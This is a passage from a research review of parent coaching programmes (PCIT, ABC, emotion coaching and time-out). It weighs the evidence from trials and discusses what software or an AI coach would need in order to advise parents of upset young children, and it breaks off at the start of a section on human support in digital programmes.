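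The later *Meta-analysis of the Efficacy and Effectiveness of Parent Child Interaction Therapy (PCIT)* (Valero-Aguayo, Rodríguez-Bocanegra and colleagues, 2021) included 39 studies that compared PCIT with a control group or another treatment, and again found an average effect of 0.87. But the results varied far more between studies than chance would explain (I² = 85%), and the researchers saw signs of possible publication bias. In the nine studies with longer follow-ups, mostly of six months or more, the difference had shrunk to 0.23 and was no longer statistically significant. Some of the comparison groups received other parenting programmes and may have caught up, so the smaller difference does not necessarily mean that the children in PCIT relapsed.

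Most of these studies relied on the ECBI, which parents fill in. A parent who has spent months learning to ignore minor misbehaviour might rate an unchanged child more favourably. The observed gains in compliance suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Bjørseth and Wichstrøm (2016), in *Effectiveness of Parent-Child Interaction Therapy (PCIT) in the Treatment of Young Children's Behavior Problems*, randomly assigned 81 Norwegian families to PCIT or the usual treatment at ordinary clinics. Mothers reported more improvement with PCIT (d = 0.64 on the ECBI), an advantage smaller than the pooled figure but realistic for a public health service.

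The ECBI measures defiance rather than distress, so a fall in scores doesn't show that a child regulates emotion better. Liao and colleagues do cite studies in which parents reported less emotional instability and dysregulation in their children after each phase. In their own study of 204 families involved with child welfare services, attending more first-phase sessions led to attending more second-phase sessions, and PCIT improved parenting and children's behaviour through that attendance. But attendance wasn't random, and families with calmer lives may have both attended more and improved more. Liao and colleagues also describe an earlier trial that reversed the phases for 12 of its 24 families. Children whose parents began with commands and limits improved more in compliance and disruptive behaviour. The trial was very small, but it suggests that a coach doesn't need to perfect a parent's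 play skills before helping with conflict.

Many families leave before treatment ends. *A Qualitative Analysis of Attrition in Parent–Child Interaction Therapy* (Ufford, Wigod and colleagues, 2022) puts attrition at 30 to 69 per cent. Valero-Aguayo and colleagues found an average of about 20 per cent among the studies that reported it, and a range of 0 to 74 per cent. *Dyadic attachment-based therapies for infants and young children with mental health problems*, which reviewed fewer studies, gives 8 to 23 per cent. Some of the spread comes from the setting, since Gese cites rates of 27 to 67 per cent in trials in community services.

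The definition of dropping out also inflates the figures. In standard PCIT, a family that leaves before reaching mastery counts as a dropout however much it has learned. Gese cites a study in which children whose families left early still improved by 0.70 standard deviations on average. When Ufford and colleagues interviewed parents who had left, the parents described successes in the first phase as well as difficulties with the treatment, and said it needed to be explained more clearly.

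It is unclear whether requiring mastery helps enough to justify losing the families who drop out. Thomas and colleagues found larger effects in studies that required mastery (1.09) than in those that did not (0.51). But Liao and colleagues cite a head-to-head comparison in which a version with a fixed number of sessions did as well or better. The direct comparison deserves more weight, because studies that require mastery probably differ from the others in other ways too. *The Long and the Short of It* (Timmer, Hawk and colleagues, 2021) compared PCIT with PC-CARE, a seven-session parenting programme, over seven weeks. PC-CARE families were 2.5 times as likely to complete seven sessions, and they reported faster improvement in that time. Software that withheld its next stage until a parent scored ten, ten and ten might lose parents it could have helped.

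### Does the coaching have to be live?

PCIT combines live coaching with teaching, homework and weekly contact with a therapist, so its overall effect doesn't show what the coaching adds. Green Rosas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which parenting programmes with live coaching had larger effects than those without it. Gese makes a similar case by comparing PCIT, which had an effect of 1.65, with the Incredible Years and Triple P, which teach much the same things without live coaching and had effects of about 0.5.

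The figure of 1.65 compares children before and after PCIT, so it includes any improvement that would have happened anyway. In Valero-Aguayo and colleagues' data, the average effect was 1.40 in before-and-after comparisons but 0.87 against control groups. Programmes also differ in much besides live coaching, so coaching may not explain the whole gap.

Shanley and Niec (2010), in *Coaching parents to change*, tested live coaching without the lengthy teaching that normally comes with it. They recruited sixty mothers of children aged two to seven from the community and randomly assigned them to receive coaching or not. After a first assessment, every mother played with her child twice, a week apart, and mothers in the coaching group received live feedback as they played. The coached mothers' parenting skills improved significantly, and coaching predicted the gains even after accounting for each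 mother's initial skill.

Shanley and Niec's study is the best evidence here that a coach's remarks can themselves change what a parent does, and within two short sessions. Change also comes early in the full therapy. Liao and colleagues cite a trial with child welfare families in which 70 per cent of the improvement in parents' behaviour had appeared by the fourth session. But Shanley and Niec's result concerns the mothers' skills, not the children's behaviour. And because they compared live feedback with no feedback, a therapist talking through the same play ten minutes later might have worked just as well.

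There is some reason to think that delayed feedback works too. VIPP-SD, the parenting programme described earlier, gives parents feedback on video recordings, while ABC relies mainly on live comments. According to Opie and colleagues, the American federal office that evaluates home-visiting programmes judged in 2023 that both had enough evidence to qualify for federal funding. Software that reviews an evening's tantrum once the child is asleep is therefore a serious alternative to live coaching.

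### Telling parents what to do, or praising what they did

Researchers divide coaches' remarks into two kinds. Directive coaching comes before the parent speaks and tells the parent what to do or say. The coach may give a command ("praise her for sharing"), model a sentence for the parent to copy, or start one for the parent to finish. In a drill, the coach asks for as many examples of one skill as the parent can manage in a minute or two. Responsive coaching comes after the parent speaks. The coach praises the skill, labels the parent's words without judgement ("that was a question"), or points out their effect on the child ("she smiled when you praised her").

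Trainers generally encourage therapists to respond more than they direct, partly because of work by Barnett and colleagues, who developed a system for coding coaches' remarks. According to Gese, the researchers coded ten minutes of each family's first coaching session. Parents who received more responsive coaching used more of the skills in the next session, while the amount of directive coaching made no difference. In a later study, Barnett and colleagues found that families who received more responsive coaching progressed faster through the first phase. Therapists had also used fewer responsive remarks and more drills with families who later dropped out.

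These findings are hard to interpret because a coach can only praise what a parent does. A mother who learns the skills easily will hear more praise and use more skills the next week, whether or not the praise helped. Barnett and colleagues themselves found that therapists gave more responsive coaching to parents who had already shown the skill in the opening count.

#### One remark at a time

Scherpbier and colleagues tried to get closer to cause and effect by looking at what a parent said immediately after each remark by the therapist. They coded five minutes of coaching from each of 49 recordings of the first three coaching sessions of 17 Dutch families. (Mizrahi's summary for clinicians, *Parent-Child Interaction Therapy*, gives 125 recordings, but the paper gives 49.) About half of the therapists' remarks were responsive, and between a quarter and a third were directive.

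When a therapist praised or named a skill the parent had just used, the parent's next utterance used it again, usually 10 to 25 per cent of the time. When the therapist modelled a skill or told the parent to use it, the parent's next utterance did so generally 18 to 32 per cent of the time. The researchers had expected responsive coaching, which praises or names what the parent has done, to work better. The result is unsurprising in hindsight, since a parent who has just heard a sentence to copy only has to repeat it. General praise such as "well done" was less effective than praise that named the skill, and parents used the skill again in at most about 10 per cent of their next utterances.

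Scherpbier and colleagues conclude that responsive coaching immediately increases parents' use of a skill, but they don't report how often parents used each skill when the therapist had said nothing, so their figures can't establish an increase. Parents made more than twenty positive statements in an average five-minute segment, so some would have followed the therapist's praise by coincidence. The number of positive statements also did not rise over the three sessions (25, 21 and 23 per segment). Questions, commands and criticisms did fall, from about 12 to 5, though significantly only among families treated in the clinic. Early coaching may therefore reduce parents' steering of the child more than it builds new habits.

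#### Two trials where style made little difference

Gese's study and one by Green Rosas and colleagues analysed the same 49 families, from two trials of PCIT for culturally diverse groups. Both used a five-minute recording of each family's second coaching session. Gese measured how brief, accurate and consistent the coaches were, how much they praised, and how often they directed or responded. None of these measures predicted how many sessions the parent needed to master the first phase, or how much the child's behaviour improved. Green Rosas and colleagues also found no link between directive or responsive coaching and how quickly parents learned.

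Coaching style predicted which parents completed treatment. Therapists made an average of 27 responsive remarks in five minutes to parents who completed it and 18 to those who dropped out (17 parents). In Gese's analysis, each additional responsive remark raised the odds of completion by about 14 per cent, and each directive remark lowered them by about 12 per cent. The result for directive remarks is fragile, because directive coaching no longer predicted dropout (p = .28) when Green Rosas and colleagues adjusted for the language of the session instead of the version of PCIT, which Gese had adjusted for.

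A coach's style could still affect learning despite these null results, because five minutes is a tiny sample of a therapy that lasts months, and only a strong relation would stand out in a group of 49 families. But designers can't cite solid evidence that praise teaches parents faster than instructions. Praise probably helps keep parents in treatment, though part of this link may arise because struggling parents give the coach less to praise and are also more likely to leave.

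None of these studies randomly assigned coaches to direct parents or respond to them, an experiment that could settle much of this. Therapists would find it hard to keep to one style for weeks, but software could easily follow random assignments. For example, each time a child wins or loses a turn, it could choose at random whether to suggest a sentence or wait and praise whatever the parent says.

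### How ABC coaches comment

ABC coaches comment less often than PCIT therapists but say more each time. *Using Attachment and Biobehavioral Catch-up with young children with developmental delays* describes the programme's ten weekly one-hour visits. The first two cover comforting the child, the next two following the child's lead, and the two after that avoiding frightening behaviour. Parents then consider how their own past affects the way they treat the child, and the last two visits reinforce what they have learned.

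According to Opie and colleagues, a coach's comment describes what the child did and how the parent responded, connects the response to one of the programme's aims, and adds what the child may gain from it. When a toddler gets hurt, for example, the coach might tell her mother, "She bumped her head and looked at you, and you picked her up. That's nurturing. It teaches her she can come to you when she's hurt."

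That comment is 26 words long, about five times the average for remarks in Gese's PCIT recordings. It gives the mother a reason as well as praise, so she may recognise the next opportunity even when it looks different. PCIT therapists sometimes give reasons too, such as pointing out that a child smiled at being praised.

ABC coaches must comment at least once a minute during a visit, and on at least half of the opportunities to do so. Over ten one-hour visits, that is at least 600 comments. Opportunities include moments when the parent misses a chance to comfort the child or follow the child's lead, so the coach can still comment when a parent is doing badly. Opie and colleagues report a study by Caron, Bernard and Dozier in which the frequency and quality of these comments predicted how much parents' sensitivity increased.

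This is also a correlation, and a warm, attentive parent may prompt better comments from the coach. But the objection that only skilled parents get feedback applies less here, because ABC coaches also comment on failures. McLaughlin and colleagues report that parents' sensitivity rises substantially when community services deliver ABC, by an amount similar to that in the clinical trials, although the community figures come from before-and-after comparisons.

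ABC is closer than PCIT to the situation in the kitchen, because comforting a distressed child is one of its main aims. Its first visits also teach parents that children need them even when they show no clear sign of distress. An alarm triggered by screaming would miss a toddler who bumps her head and only looks up.

### What software would have to match

PCIT's trainers have written down what good coaching should be like, which gives developers a specification of sorts. Gese tested therapists in the two trials against five recommendations from a standard manual:

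| Quality | Recommendation for five minutes of coaching | What therapists did on average | Sessions that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Five words or fewer per remark | 5.1 words | 57% |
| Praise | At least ten praises, half of them labelled | 20 praises, 68% of them labelled | 88% |
| Accuracy | No more than three mistakes | 91% accurate | 80% |
| Consistency | No more than three skills left without a response | Responded to 62% of skills | 29% |
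| Balance | More responsive than directive remarks | 24 responsive, 20 directive | 67% |

Only 8 per cent of sessions met all five. Many of the therapists were students, but the results still show how demanding the task is. Software seems to have its easiest advantage over people in consistency, because it doesn't get tired or distracted. The size of the benefit is unclear, though, because consistency predicted none of the outcomes in Gese's study. Gese suggests that occasional praise may be enough to establish a habit.

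Responding quickly enough would be harder for software. In Green Rosas and colleagues' recordings, parents spoke on average 54 times in five minutes in English sessions and 69 times in Spanish ones, or once every four to six seconds. If software took five seconds to transcribe a sentence, classify it and reply, the parent would often have said something else by then, and the praise would seem to refer to that. Human coaches don't always respond in time either. In the Dutch recordings, between 61 and 73 per cent of labelled praises came directly after the skill they referred to. Remarks in the earpiece also need to be short, because a long one overlaps with the child's next sentence.

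Accuracy depends on tone as well as words. Gese gives the example of a parent who asks "You're building a house?" and a therapist who mistakenly praises it as a behaviour description. Only the parent's rising voice marks the sentence as a question, and a plain transcript may lose it. A coach that often makes this mistake could reward the questions it is supposed to discourage. In *Study Protocol*, which describes a trial of PCIT with child welfare families, human coders train for 20 hours and then must maintain 80 per cent agreement with one another. Software that misjudged one utterance in five would make about eleven mistakes in every five minutes of an English session. Gese found no link between accuracy and outcomes, but nearly all the therapists were accurate, so the finding is little evidence about a coach that is often wrong.

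A coach's praise also has to suit what the parent can already do. If a father has never given labelled praise, the coach has none to praise and may have to supply the first few sentences for him. Later the coach can wait for him to come up with his own and praise that, and later still say nothing. Therapists don't necessarily make this shift quickly. In the Dutch study, directive remarks made up 29 per cent of what therapists said in the first session and 30 per cent in the third. Software could count how often a parent uses each skill and prompt less as the count rises.

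Counting skills is easy to automate but leaves out part of what the therapist teaches. The test for finishing the first phase counts praise, reflection and description, but not imitation or enjoyment. A father could pass it by saying all thirty sentences in a flat voice, though a therapist behind the mirror would notice that he wasn't enjoying himself.

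## What a coach should tell a parent whose child is upset

PCIT and ABC both coach parents live, but they teach different responses to a child's distress. A PCIT therapist may teach a father to look away while his son whines, whereas an ABC coach would want him to go to the boy. In a third approach, emotion coaching, the father names the boy's feeling before he says anything about the behaviour. Developers who copied the earpiece and timing of these programmes would still have to decide what the software should tell parents.

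### Ignoring, comforting and naming the feeling

PCIT comes from the behavioural tradition, which holds that the consequences of a behaviour make it more or less likely to happen again. An adult's attention is a strong reward for a young child, even when the adult is scolding. PCIT parents therefore learn selective ignoring, which requires both ignoring minor misbehaviour such as whining and praising the opposite behaviour as soon as it appears. The father looks away while the boy whines for a turn, then looks back as soon as the boy asks in an ordinary voice and says "thank you for asking nicely".

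Time-out applies the same reasoning to defiance. *The Role of Time-Out in a Comprehensive Approach for Addressing Challenging Behaviors* (Dunlap, Fox and colleagues) likens it to an extended form of selective ignoring. *Time-Out with Young Children* (Woodfield, Brodd and Hetrick, 2021), a review for PCIT therapists, describes the steps. The parent gives a clear, reasonable instruction and warns once if the child doesn't comply. If the child still refuses, he spends two or three minutes somewhere dull, usually with the parent still in the room. The parent ends the time-out when the child has been quiet for about five seconds, and the child must then follow the original instruction.

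The details of how a parent uses time-out affect how well it works. In one study that Woodfield and colleagues cite, disruptive preschoolers followed 78 per cent of instructions when the parent decided when time-out ended, and 44 per cent when the child decided. In another, children who got a warning needed an average of two time-outs, compared with seven for children who got none.

ABC is based on attachment theory, in which crying is a request for help, so ignoring a crying child leaves that request unanswered whether or not the child cries less later. The randomised trials described earlier support ABC's emphasis on comfort, and *Attachment-Based Parenting Interventions and Evidence of Changes in Toddler Attachment Patterns* adds a follow-up at age nine. Children whose parents had received ABC rated their attachment to their parents as more secure than children in the comparison group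 did, though only 100 of the 212 children enrolled took part in the follow-up. However, standard ABC is for children aged six months to two years, and the boy in the kitchen is four.

Emotion coaching comes from the psychologist John Gottman, who observed how families handle feelings and described four styles of parent. Burkhardt, Röösli and Müller (2024), in *The Tuning in to Kids parenting program delivered online improves emotion socialization*, summarise them. A dismissing parent cheers the child up or distracts him, often kindly. A disapproving parent criticises or punishes the feeling, and a laissez-faire parent accepts it but gives no guidance. An emotion-coaching parent follows five steps:

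1. Notice the emotion, ideally while it is still mild.
2. Treat it as a chance for closeness and teaching.
3. Listen with empathy and accept the feeling.
4. Help the child put it into words.
5. Help solve the problem if necessary, while setting limits on behaviour.

A parent can accept every feeling without accepting every behaviour. Cheering a child up or putting on a cartoon doesn't teach him what he was feeling.

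The three approaches overlap more than these summaries suggest. Woodfield and colleagues advise against time-out for tantrums, and against giving instructions to a child who is hurt, tired or hungry. For a child overwhelmed by disappointment, they recommend "time-in", in which the parent sits close, stays calm, and names and accepts the feeling. This closely resembles Gottman's third and fourth steps. *Generation time-out grows up* (Xu, Tully and Dadds, 2024) also defends time-out, but lists temper tantrums among the behaviours that time-out typically targets. A coach "based on behavioural principles" could therefore tell a parent either to put a screaming child in time-out or to sit with the child.

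### Trials that taught parents to work with feelings

The largest effects come from PCIT-Emotion Development (PCIT-ED), a version of PCIT that *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Parent-Child Psychotherapy Targeting Emotion Development* (Luby et al., 2018) tested as a treatment for depression in young children. PCIT-ED adds eight sessions on emotion to twelve sessions of ordinary PCIT. Parents and children talk through upsetting events, and therapists also stage some in the clinic, including an exercise meant to make the child feel guilty. Through the earpiece, the therapist helps the parent tolerate and accept the child's feeling and help the child through it. The mother of one five-year-old said she had got into the habit of telling him not to cry, and had learned that she needed to tolerate his feelings before they could work on a different reaction.

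The researchers randomly assigned 229 children aged three to six with major depression to PCIT-ED or to an 18-week waiting list. Among the 191 who completed the final assessment, 22 per cent of the treated children still had depression, against 75 per cent of those who had waited. Parents in the treatment group reported fewer mood swings (d = 1.21) and better emotion regulation (d = 0.69) in their children, and were less inclined to play down their children's feelings (d = 0.70). Oppositional defiant disorder, a pattern of persistent anger and defiance, affected 14 per cent of the treated children and 38 per cent of those who had waited.

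These differences are very large, but a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat. The clinicians who judged the children did not know which group each family was in, but they relied on interviews with parents, who did know. The treated children also had their final assessment about a month later than the others, which gave them longer to recover on their own. *Dyadic attachment-based therapies for infants and young children with mental health problems* describes a later analysis in which one benefit, a reduction in callous and unemotional traits, was still present 18 weeks after treatment.

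The trial tested all twenty sessions together, so it can't show how much the eight on emotion contributed. *Evidence for decreased maladaptive guilt following PCIT-ED for depression* cites research that found those eight sessions specifically changed how children's brains respond to reward and how parents respond to children's emotions. Even so, the trial doesn't show that a typical four-year-old does better when his father names his feelings than when his father ignores his whining.

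Tuning in to Kids, an Australian programme, teaches Gottman's five steps to groups of parents. They meet for six weekly sessions, practise through role play and try the steps at home. *The Prevention of Anxiety and Depression in Early Childhood* describes two early trials with about 200 parents each. In the first, parents reported dismissing emotions much less (partial η² = 0.25) and doing more emotion coaching (0.15), and children's problem behaviour became less intense (0.09). Partial η² is the share of variation in scores that a factor accounts for, after excluding variation explained by other factors. Researchers usually call 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

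Burkhardt and colleagues tested an online version with 141 Swiss parents of children aged three to six and found smaller effects. Compared with a waiting list, parents became less dismissive and disapproving (both 0.03), and children had fewer behaviour problems (0.04). Parents did not do significantly more emotion coaching. Taken at face value, these results suggest that parents learned to react less negatively without learning the five steps.

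The Swiss results may not be reliable. By the six-month follow-up, 43 per cent of the data on some measures were missing. The researchers filled the gaps with a method that normally produces several different versions of the data, but their five versions were identical. Average scores for emotion coaching also fell sharply in both groups, which is odd for parents who had just taken a course in it and suggests a problem with the missing answers. The children in the programme also had more problems at the start, so they had more room to improve.

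As in the PCIT studies, parents also report most of the outcomes, and the course may have changed how they rate their children. Emotion coaching is a sensible basis for what a coach says, but the evidence that it changes children, and not just how parents rate them, is weaker than the evidence for ABC or PCIT.

*Review of Emotion Regulation Psychosocial Interventions for Children and Adolescents with ADHD* describes a therapy in which PCIT coaches prompt parents of preschoolers with ADHD to use emotion coaching during play. In a pilot study, children's emotion regulation and behaviour improved, and the improvements were still present six months later.

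### The dispute over time-out

In 2014, *Time* magazine published an article by Daniel Siegel and Tina Payne Bryson called "'Time-outs' are hurting your child". Critics who draw on attachment theory argue that a child who is out of control needs an adult's help to calm down, and that time-out withdraws the adult at that moment. They say the child experiences this as rejection, which weakens his attachment and leaves him no better at handling emotion. They worry most about children who have been abused or neglected, because being sent away may revive those experiences.

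Behavioural researchers reply that this describes a bad time-out. A good one is brief and calm, the child knows about it in advance, and the relationship is otherwise warm. Psychologists introduced time-out in the 1960s as an alternative to harsher punishment, including hitting. The child learns that his parent stays calm however loudly he screams, and that the separation ends. Woodfield and colleagues add that a child who screams in time-out may be protesting against a new rule rather than in distress, though they acknowledge that few researchers have asked children what time-out is like.

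*Time-out under scrutiny* (Roach, McLean and colleagues, 2025) reports that a co-author of the *Time* article largely took back the claim in a later piece, saying it was aimed at punitive uses of time-out. The IU School of Medicine says that the American Academy of Pediatrics and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encourage time-out within a strong, positive relationship.

Several studies have looked for the predicted harm:

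- Rachel Knight and colleagues used data from nearly 1,400 families in *Longitudinal Relationship Between Time-Out and Child Emotional and Behavioral Functioning* (2020). At age three, 28 per cent of parents used time-out, according to a press release from Newswise. Wolters Kluwer (2019), the journal's publisher, reports no difference in emotional and behavioural health up to fifth grade between children whose parents did and did not use it.
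- Roach, Lechowicz and colleagues (2022), in *Using Time-out for Child Conduct Problems in the Context of Trauma*, followed 205 families through a parenting programme that included time-out. Children who had been through a lot of adversity improved at least as much as the others.
- The 2025 survey by Roach and colleagues asked 474 Australian caregivers of children aged six to eight how they carried out time-out. The closer they came to the recommended procedure, the less insecure their children's attachment was, and this link was stronger for children with more adversity.
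- Xu and colleagues asked 407 students and 535 other young adults to recall their childhoods. In both groups, those who remembered better-run time-outs had better mental health. They also had less avoidant attachment, but only among the students.

None of these studies randomly assigned families to use time-out. Easygoing children are easier to put in time-out properly, which could explain the results of both surveys. The surveys also mainly compare good time-outs with bad ones, so they can't show that a good time-out is better than none. Mark Dadds is an author of three of the four studies. Still, if ordinary time-out did serious lasting damage, Knight's study would probably have shown signs of it.

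Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a time-out. Roach and colleagues write that experts don't consider it time-out if a parent does it in anger or when the child hasn't misbehaved. Excluding those cases makes the technique almost safe by definition. But about a third of the caregivers in their survey had used time-out when a child was anxious, and only 23 per cent of the students who had experienced it remembered their parents being calm. So time-out can be safe as therapists teach it and still go wrong in many homes.

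An AI coach should not introduce time-out to a father whose son is already screaming, because the procedure depends on a calm parent and an explanation given beforehand. The coach could teach him the steps on a quiet evening, and later remind him of them only if he has practised and his son has refused a fair instruction.

### Four upset children

The table shows what a parent might do under each approach in four situations. The entries for ABC extend its principles to an older child than it was designed for.

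| What happens | Standard PCIT | ABC | Emotion coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy loses a game and cries | Sit close, name the disappointment, praise him when he starts to pick up the pieces | Hold him or stay beside him until he settles | "You wanted to win. Losing feels rotten." Later, plan for next time |
| He hits his sister | "Put your hands in your lap." Time-out if he refuses | Stop him without frightening him, then comfort both children | "You're furious. I won't let you hit her." Then find another way to settle it |
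| He falls and cuts his knee | Comfort him and give no instructions | Comfort him, even if he barely cries | Comfort him: "That hurt, and it gave you a fright." |
| He screams for sweets in a shop | Repeat the refusal, ignore whining, stay close if he is overwhelmed | Comfort him without buying the sweets | "You really want them. We're not buying sweets today." |

The approaches lead to the same advice about the cut knee, and to nearly the same advice about the lost game if the coach uses the modern version of PCIT. A crude version that treated all crying as a bid for attention would have the father ignore a boy who is simply sad.

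When a boy is hitting his sister, a coach can't recite Gottman's steps in order, because they put setting a limit last and the sister needs it right away. The father has to catch the boy's hand or move the children apart before he talks about feelings. If the boy hits again, PCIT and emotion coaching differ on whether the father should use a time-out or keep talking. ABC offers the least help here because discipline is not one of its aims.

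The sweets are the hardest case. Under all three approaches, buying them would be a mistake because the boy would learn that screaming works. The approaches differ on whether comforting him also rewards the screaming. If he is screaming to get the sweets, a hug does no harm as long as no sweets follow, but if he has learned that screaming gets his father's attention, a hug may encourage more of it. A coach that hears only one episode can't tell which is true.

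Even within PCIT, the right response can change within a minute. Woodfield and colleagues recommend ignoring whining but staying close to a child who is overwhelmed, and a child can go from whining to being overwhelmed while a parent waits to pay. The parent can see this change in the child's face, but software that listens through a phone can only hear the child.

### What the coach has to know first

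The cause matters most, because the same scream can come from pain, hunger, disappointment or a refused request. A boy who hasn't eaten since noon needs dinner more than talk about his feelings. The coach also has to know whether the parent gave an instruction, because in PCIT time-out is justified only if the child refused one.

A coach should check for immediate danger before looking for the cause of the child's distress, even if the cause matters just as much. If it doesn't know that a father is heating a pan of oil, it might send him across the kitchen to his child with the pan still on the flame.

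A child's age rules out some advice. Woodfield and colleagues describe standard time-out as suitable from a developmental age of about two and a half, and unsuitable under two. *Attachment-Based Parenting Interventions and Evidence of Changes in Toddler Attachment Patterns* explains that the toddler version of PCIT instead has parents actively support a distressed child. A four-year-old with the language of a two-year-old may not understand a time-out warning, so an app needs more than the child's birthday to decide whether to suggest time-out.

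A child's history can change the meaning of what the coach hears. The five-year-old in the PCIT-ED trial often said "No one likes me", although his mother could see that other children liked him. Software might classify that sentence, spoken in a plaintive voice, as whining and tell his mother to ignore it. In a depressed child it is a symptom, and the therapist coached her to help him reconsider it. *Trauma-Focused Tuning in to Kids* (Havighurst, Murphy and Kehoe, 2021) describes a longer, ten-week version of the emotion-coaching programme for parents of children with complex trauma. The 77 parents reported improvements, but the study had no comparison group.

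A coach does more harm by mistaking pain for whining than by mistaking whining for pain. The first mistake leads a father to ignore a hurt child, while the second only makes him check on a child who is fine. One unnecessary check is harmless, but dozens a week would give the child fewer chances to settle by himself and could teach him that whining works.

In a family with three outbursts a day, a coach that identified the cause correctly 19 times out of 20 would still be wrong about once a week. The safest opening prompt therefore suits almost any cause, such as "make the pan safe, then go and see what happened". The father can then tell the coach what he found, or ignore it if he already knows what to do. The coach should advise ignoring a child only after the parent has confirmed that the child is safe and unhurt.

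### When a tantrum needs more than coaching

Most tantrums are short. Potegal, Kosorok and Davidson (2003), in *Temper Tantrums in Young Children*, analysed parents' accounts of tantrums in children aged eighteen months to five years. Tantrums most often lasted 30 to 60 seconds, and three-quarters were over within five minutes. A boy who cries for five minutes after losing a game is within the ordinary range.

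In *Temper Tantrums in Healthy Versus Depressed and Disruptive Preschoolers*, Belden, Thomson and Luby (2008) looked for tantrum features that distinguish children with a psychiatric disorder. They suggested that parents consider a referral if a child's tantrums last more than 25 minutes on average. The other warning signs were aggression towards people or objects in most tantrums, deliberate self-injury, very frequent tantrums, and usually being unable to calm down without help. The last sign should be interpreted with care, since it is normal for a two-year-old to need his father's help to calm down.

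The 25-minute figure comes from caregivers' reports, so a phone's timings may not match it, even though a phone could time tantrums more accurately than a parent remembers them. For example, a caregiver may count ten minutes of sulking that a microphone would miss. The figure is also an average, so a single hour-long tantrum after a missed nap doesn't meet it.

A high average tantrum length is a reason to see a doctor, but it does not establish that a child has depression. Luby and colleagues put the prevalence of depression in early childhood at 1 to 2 per cent, so most children whom an app flagged for long tantrums would probably not have it. Diagnosis takes much more checking, as their own recruitment shows. Of 1,378 children whose caregivers completed a short checklist, 811 scored high enough for a telephone interview. The researchers invited 369 of those for an assessment in person,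 and 229 entered the trial. A child who repeatedly bites himself or bangs his head, however, needs a clinician's attention no matter how quickly the tantrum ends.

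## Parenting programmes delivered by video, app and chatbot

Most families who could benefit from a parenting therapist never see one. Only about 10 per cent of children who need mental health services receive treatment, according to *Pocket Parent-Child Interaction Therapy (PCIT) Online for Young Children With Disruptive Behaviors* (Jent, Golson and colleagues, 2025). Digital parent training can reach more families with less of a therapist's time. In some programmes, a therapist meets parents by video call instead of in a clinic. Others offer an online course, with or without a person to encourage the parent, and some now add a chatbot.

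A PCIT therapist watches the parent with the child, decides when the parent is ready for the next stage, and notices when a family stops coming. Digital programmes divide these jobs differently:

| Programme | Who sees the parent with the child | Who decides when to move on | Who notices if the parent stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIT by video call | A therapist, live | The therapist | The therapist |
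| Weekly therapy plus an app | A therapist, in sessions and on home videos | The therapist | The therapist, partly through the app |
| Online course with a supporter | Nobody | The software | The supporter and the software |
| Online course alone | Nobody | The parent or the software | The software, at most |
| Chatbot plus a parents' group | Nobody | The group's timetable | The therapist who runs the group |

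### A therapist on a video call

In internet-delivered PCIT, the parent and child play at home in front of a camera while a therapist watches and coaches the parent live. *Telehealth Treatment of Behavior Problems in Young Children With Developmental Delay* (2023), by Daniel Bagner and colleagues, reports a trial of this approach with 150 three-year-olds who had a developmental delay and behaviour problems. The researchers randomly assigned half the families to 20 weeks of PCIT by video, in English or Spanish, and half to the usual referrals. More than half the children came from families in extreme poverty or on low incomes.

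Children in the PCIT group had fewer behaviour problems than the comparison group after treatment (d = 0.48), and the difference was as large a year later (d = 0.50). Among children with data at the end of treatment, 74 per cent of the PCIT group had improved by a clinically significant amount, against 42 per cent of the comparison group. The difference in these percentages was no longer statistically significant after a year. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, the researchers thought the effects might be fading. But the average difference held steady, so the yes-or-no cut-off may just be a less sensitive measure than the average.

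The Hospitalist also gives the average problem scores, which fell from 61.2 to 53.8 with PCIT and from 64.1 to 59.5 without it. The comparison children started about three points worse, and scores fell 2.8 points more with PCIT, which is about half the 5.7-point gap between the groups at the end.

The researchers collected parents' opinions and also watched the children during a tidying-up task. Over the year, the rate at which children followed instructions roughly doubled in the PCIT group and rose by about a third in the comparison group. Parents who had PCIT reported a somewhat larger fall in harsh and inconsistent discipline (d = 0.24), but their stress fell no more than other parents' did. *Telerehabilitation in children and adolescents with intellectual disability*, a review, describes a further analysis in which PCIT made children less resistant at bedtime, and lower resistance was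 associated with better sleep six months later.

Based on the percentages, about 140 of the 150 children had data at the end of treatment. That is an excellent follow-up rate for a trial, although a family can return for an assessment without having attended every session.

No families in the trial had PCIT in a clinic, so the results can't show whether it works less well by video. The trial took place at a single site, and the researchers supplied the equipment, so a family with an old phone and a poor connection might do worse. Cathy Haut, a nurse practitioner, told The Hospitalist that she has had trouble with dropped connections, background noise and phone cameras that don't capture both parent and child. A delay would also make the therapist's praise arrive late.

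Video coaching reaches families who live far from a clinic. *Virtual Delivery of Parent Coaching Interventions in Early Childhood Mental Health* includes an Australian study in which 27 rural families had an average of 13 sessions of parent-child interaction therapy (PCIT) entirely by video. The study had no comparison group.

### An app between weekly sessions

Parents who see a therapist once a week are on their own for the other six days. In *Optimizing Engagement in Behavioral Parent Training*, Jones, Loiselle and colleagues (2021) tried using a phone to support parents between sessions. They started from Helping the Noncompliant Child, a programme with two phases much like PCIT's. It has weekly sessions, a midweek phone call and daily practice at home.

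The researchers added an app called Tantrum Tamers. Parents used it to answer daily questions about their practice, get reminders, and watch videos of the skills. They could also film a practice session each week for the therapist to comment on. The therapist could see parents' answers before the midweek call, which became a video call.

The researchers randomly assigned 101 low-income families with children aged three to eight to the standard programme (54) or the version with the app (47). Among families who completed treatment, those with the app took part in 86 per cent of midweek calls, while those without it took part in 60 per cent. They also scored higher for practice at home (88.5 against 80 per cent) and finished in 11.6 weeks instead of 14.2. Both groups needed about ten sessions, so the app seems to have shortened treatment by reducing the number of missed weeks.

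These comparisons leave out many of the families. The app failed for 16 of the 47 families who had it for at least half of their treatment, often because of Apple's software updates. The researchers excluded these families and everyone who dropped out, which left 22 families with the app and 40 without. When the researchers included dropouts and used counts of calls and homework instead of percentages, the app's advantages were no longer statistically significant. Dropout was no lower with the app (32 per cent) than without it (26 per cent). Parents who left mostly cited problems with health, work, transport or housing, which reminders can't solve.

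A later analysis of the trial is more encouraging about the children. Both groups had improved by the end of treatment, but six months later the app families had kept more of their gains in children's behaviour and in the positive parenting that observers recorded. The app did several things at once, so the trial can't show which of them helped. Parents rated the daily reminders as its least useful part.

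### Does it help to have a person on hand?

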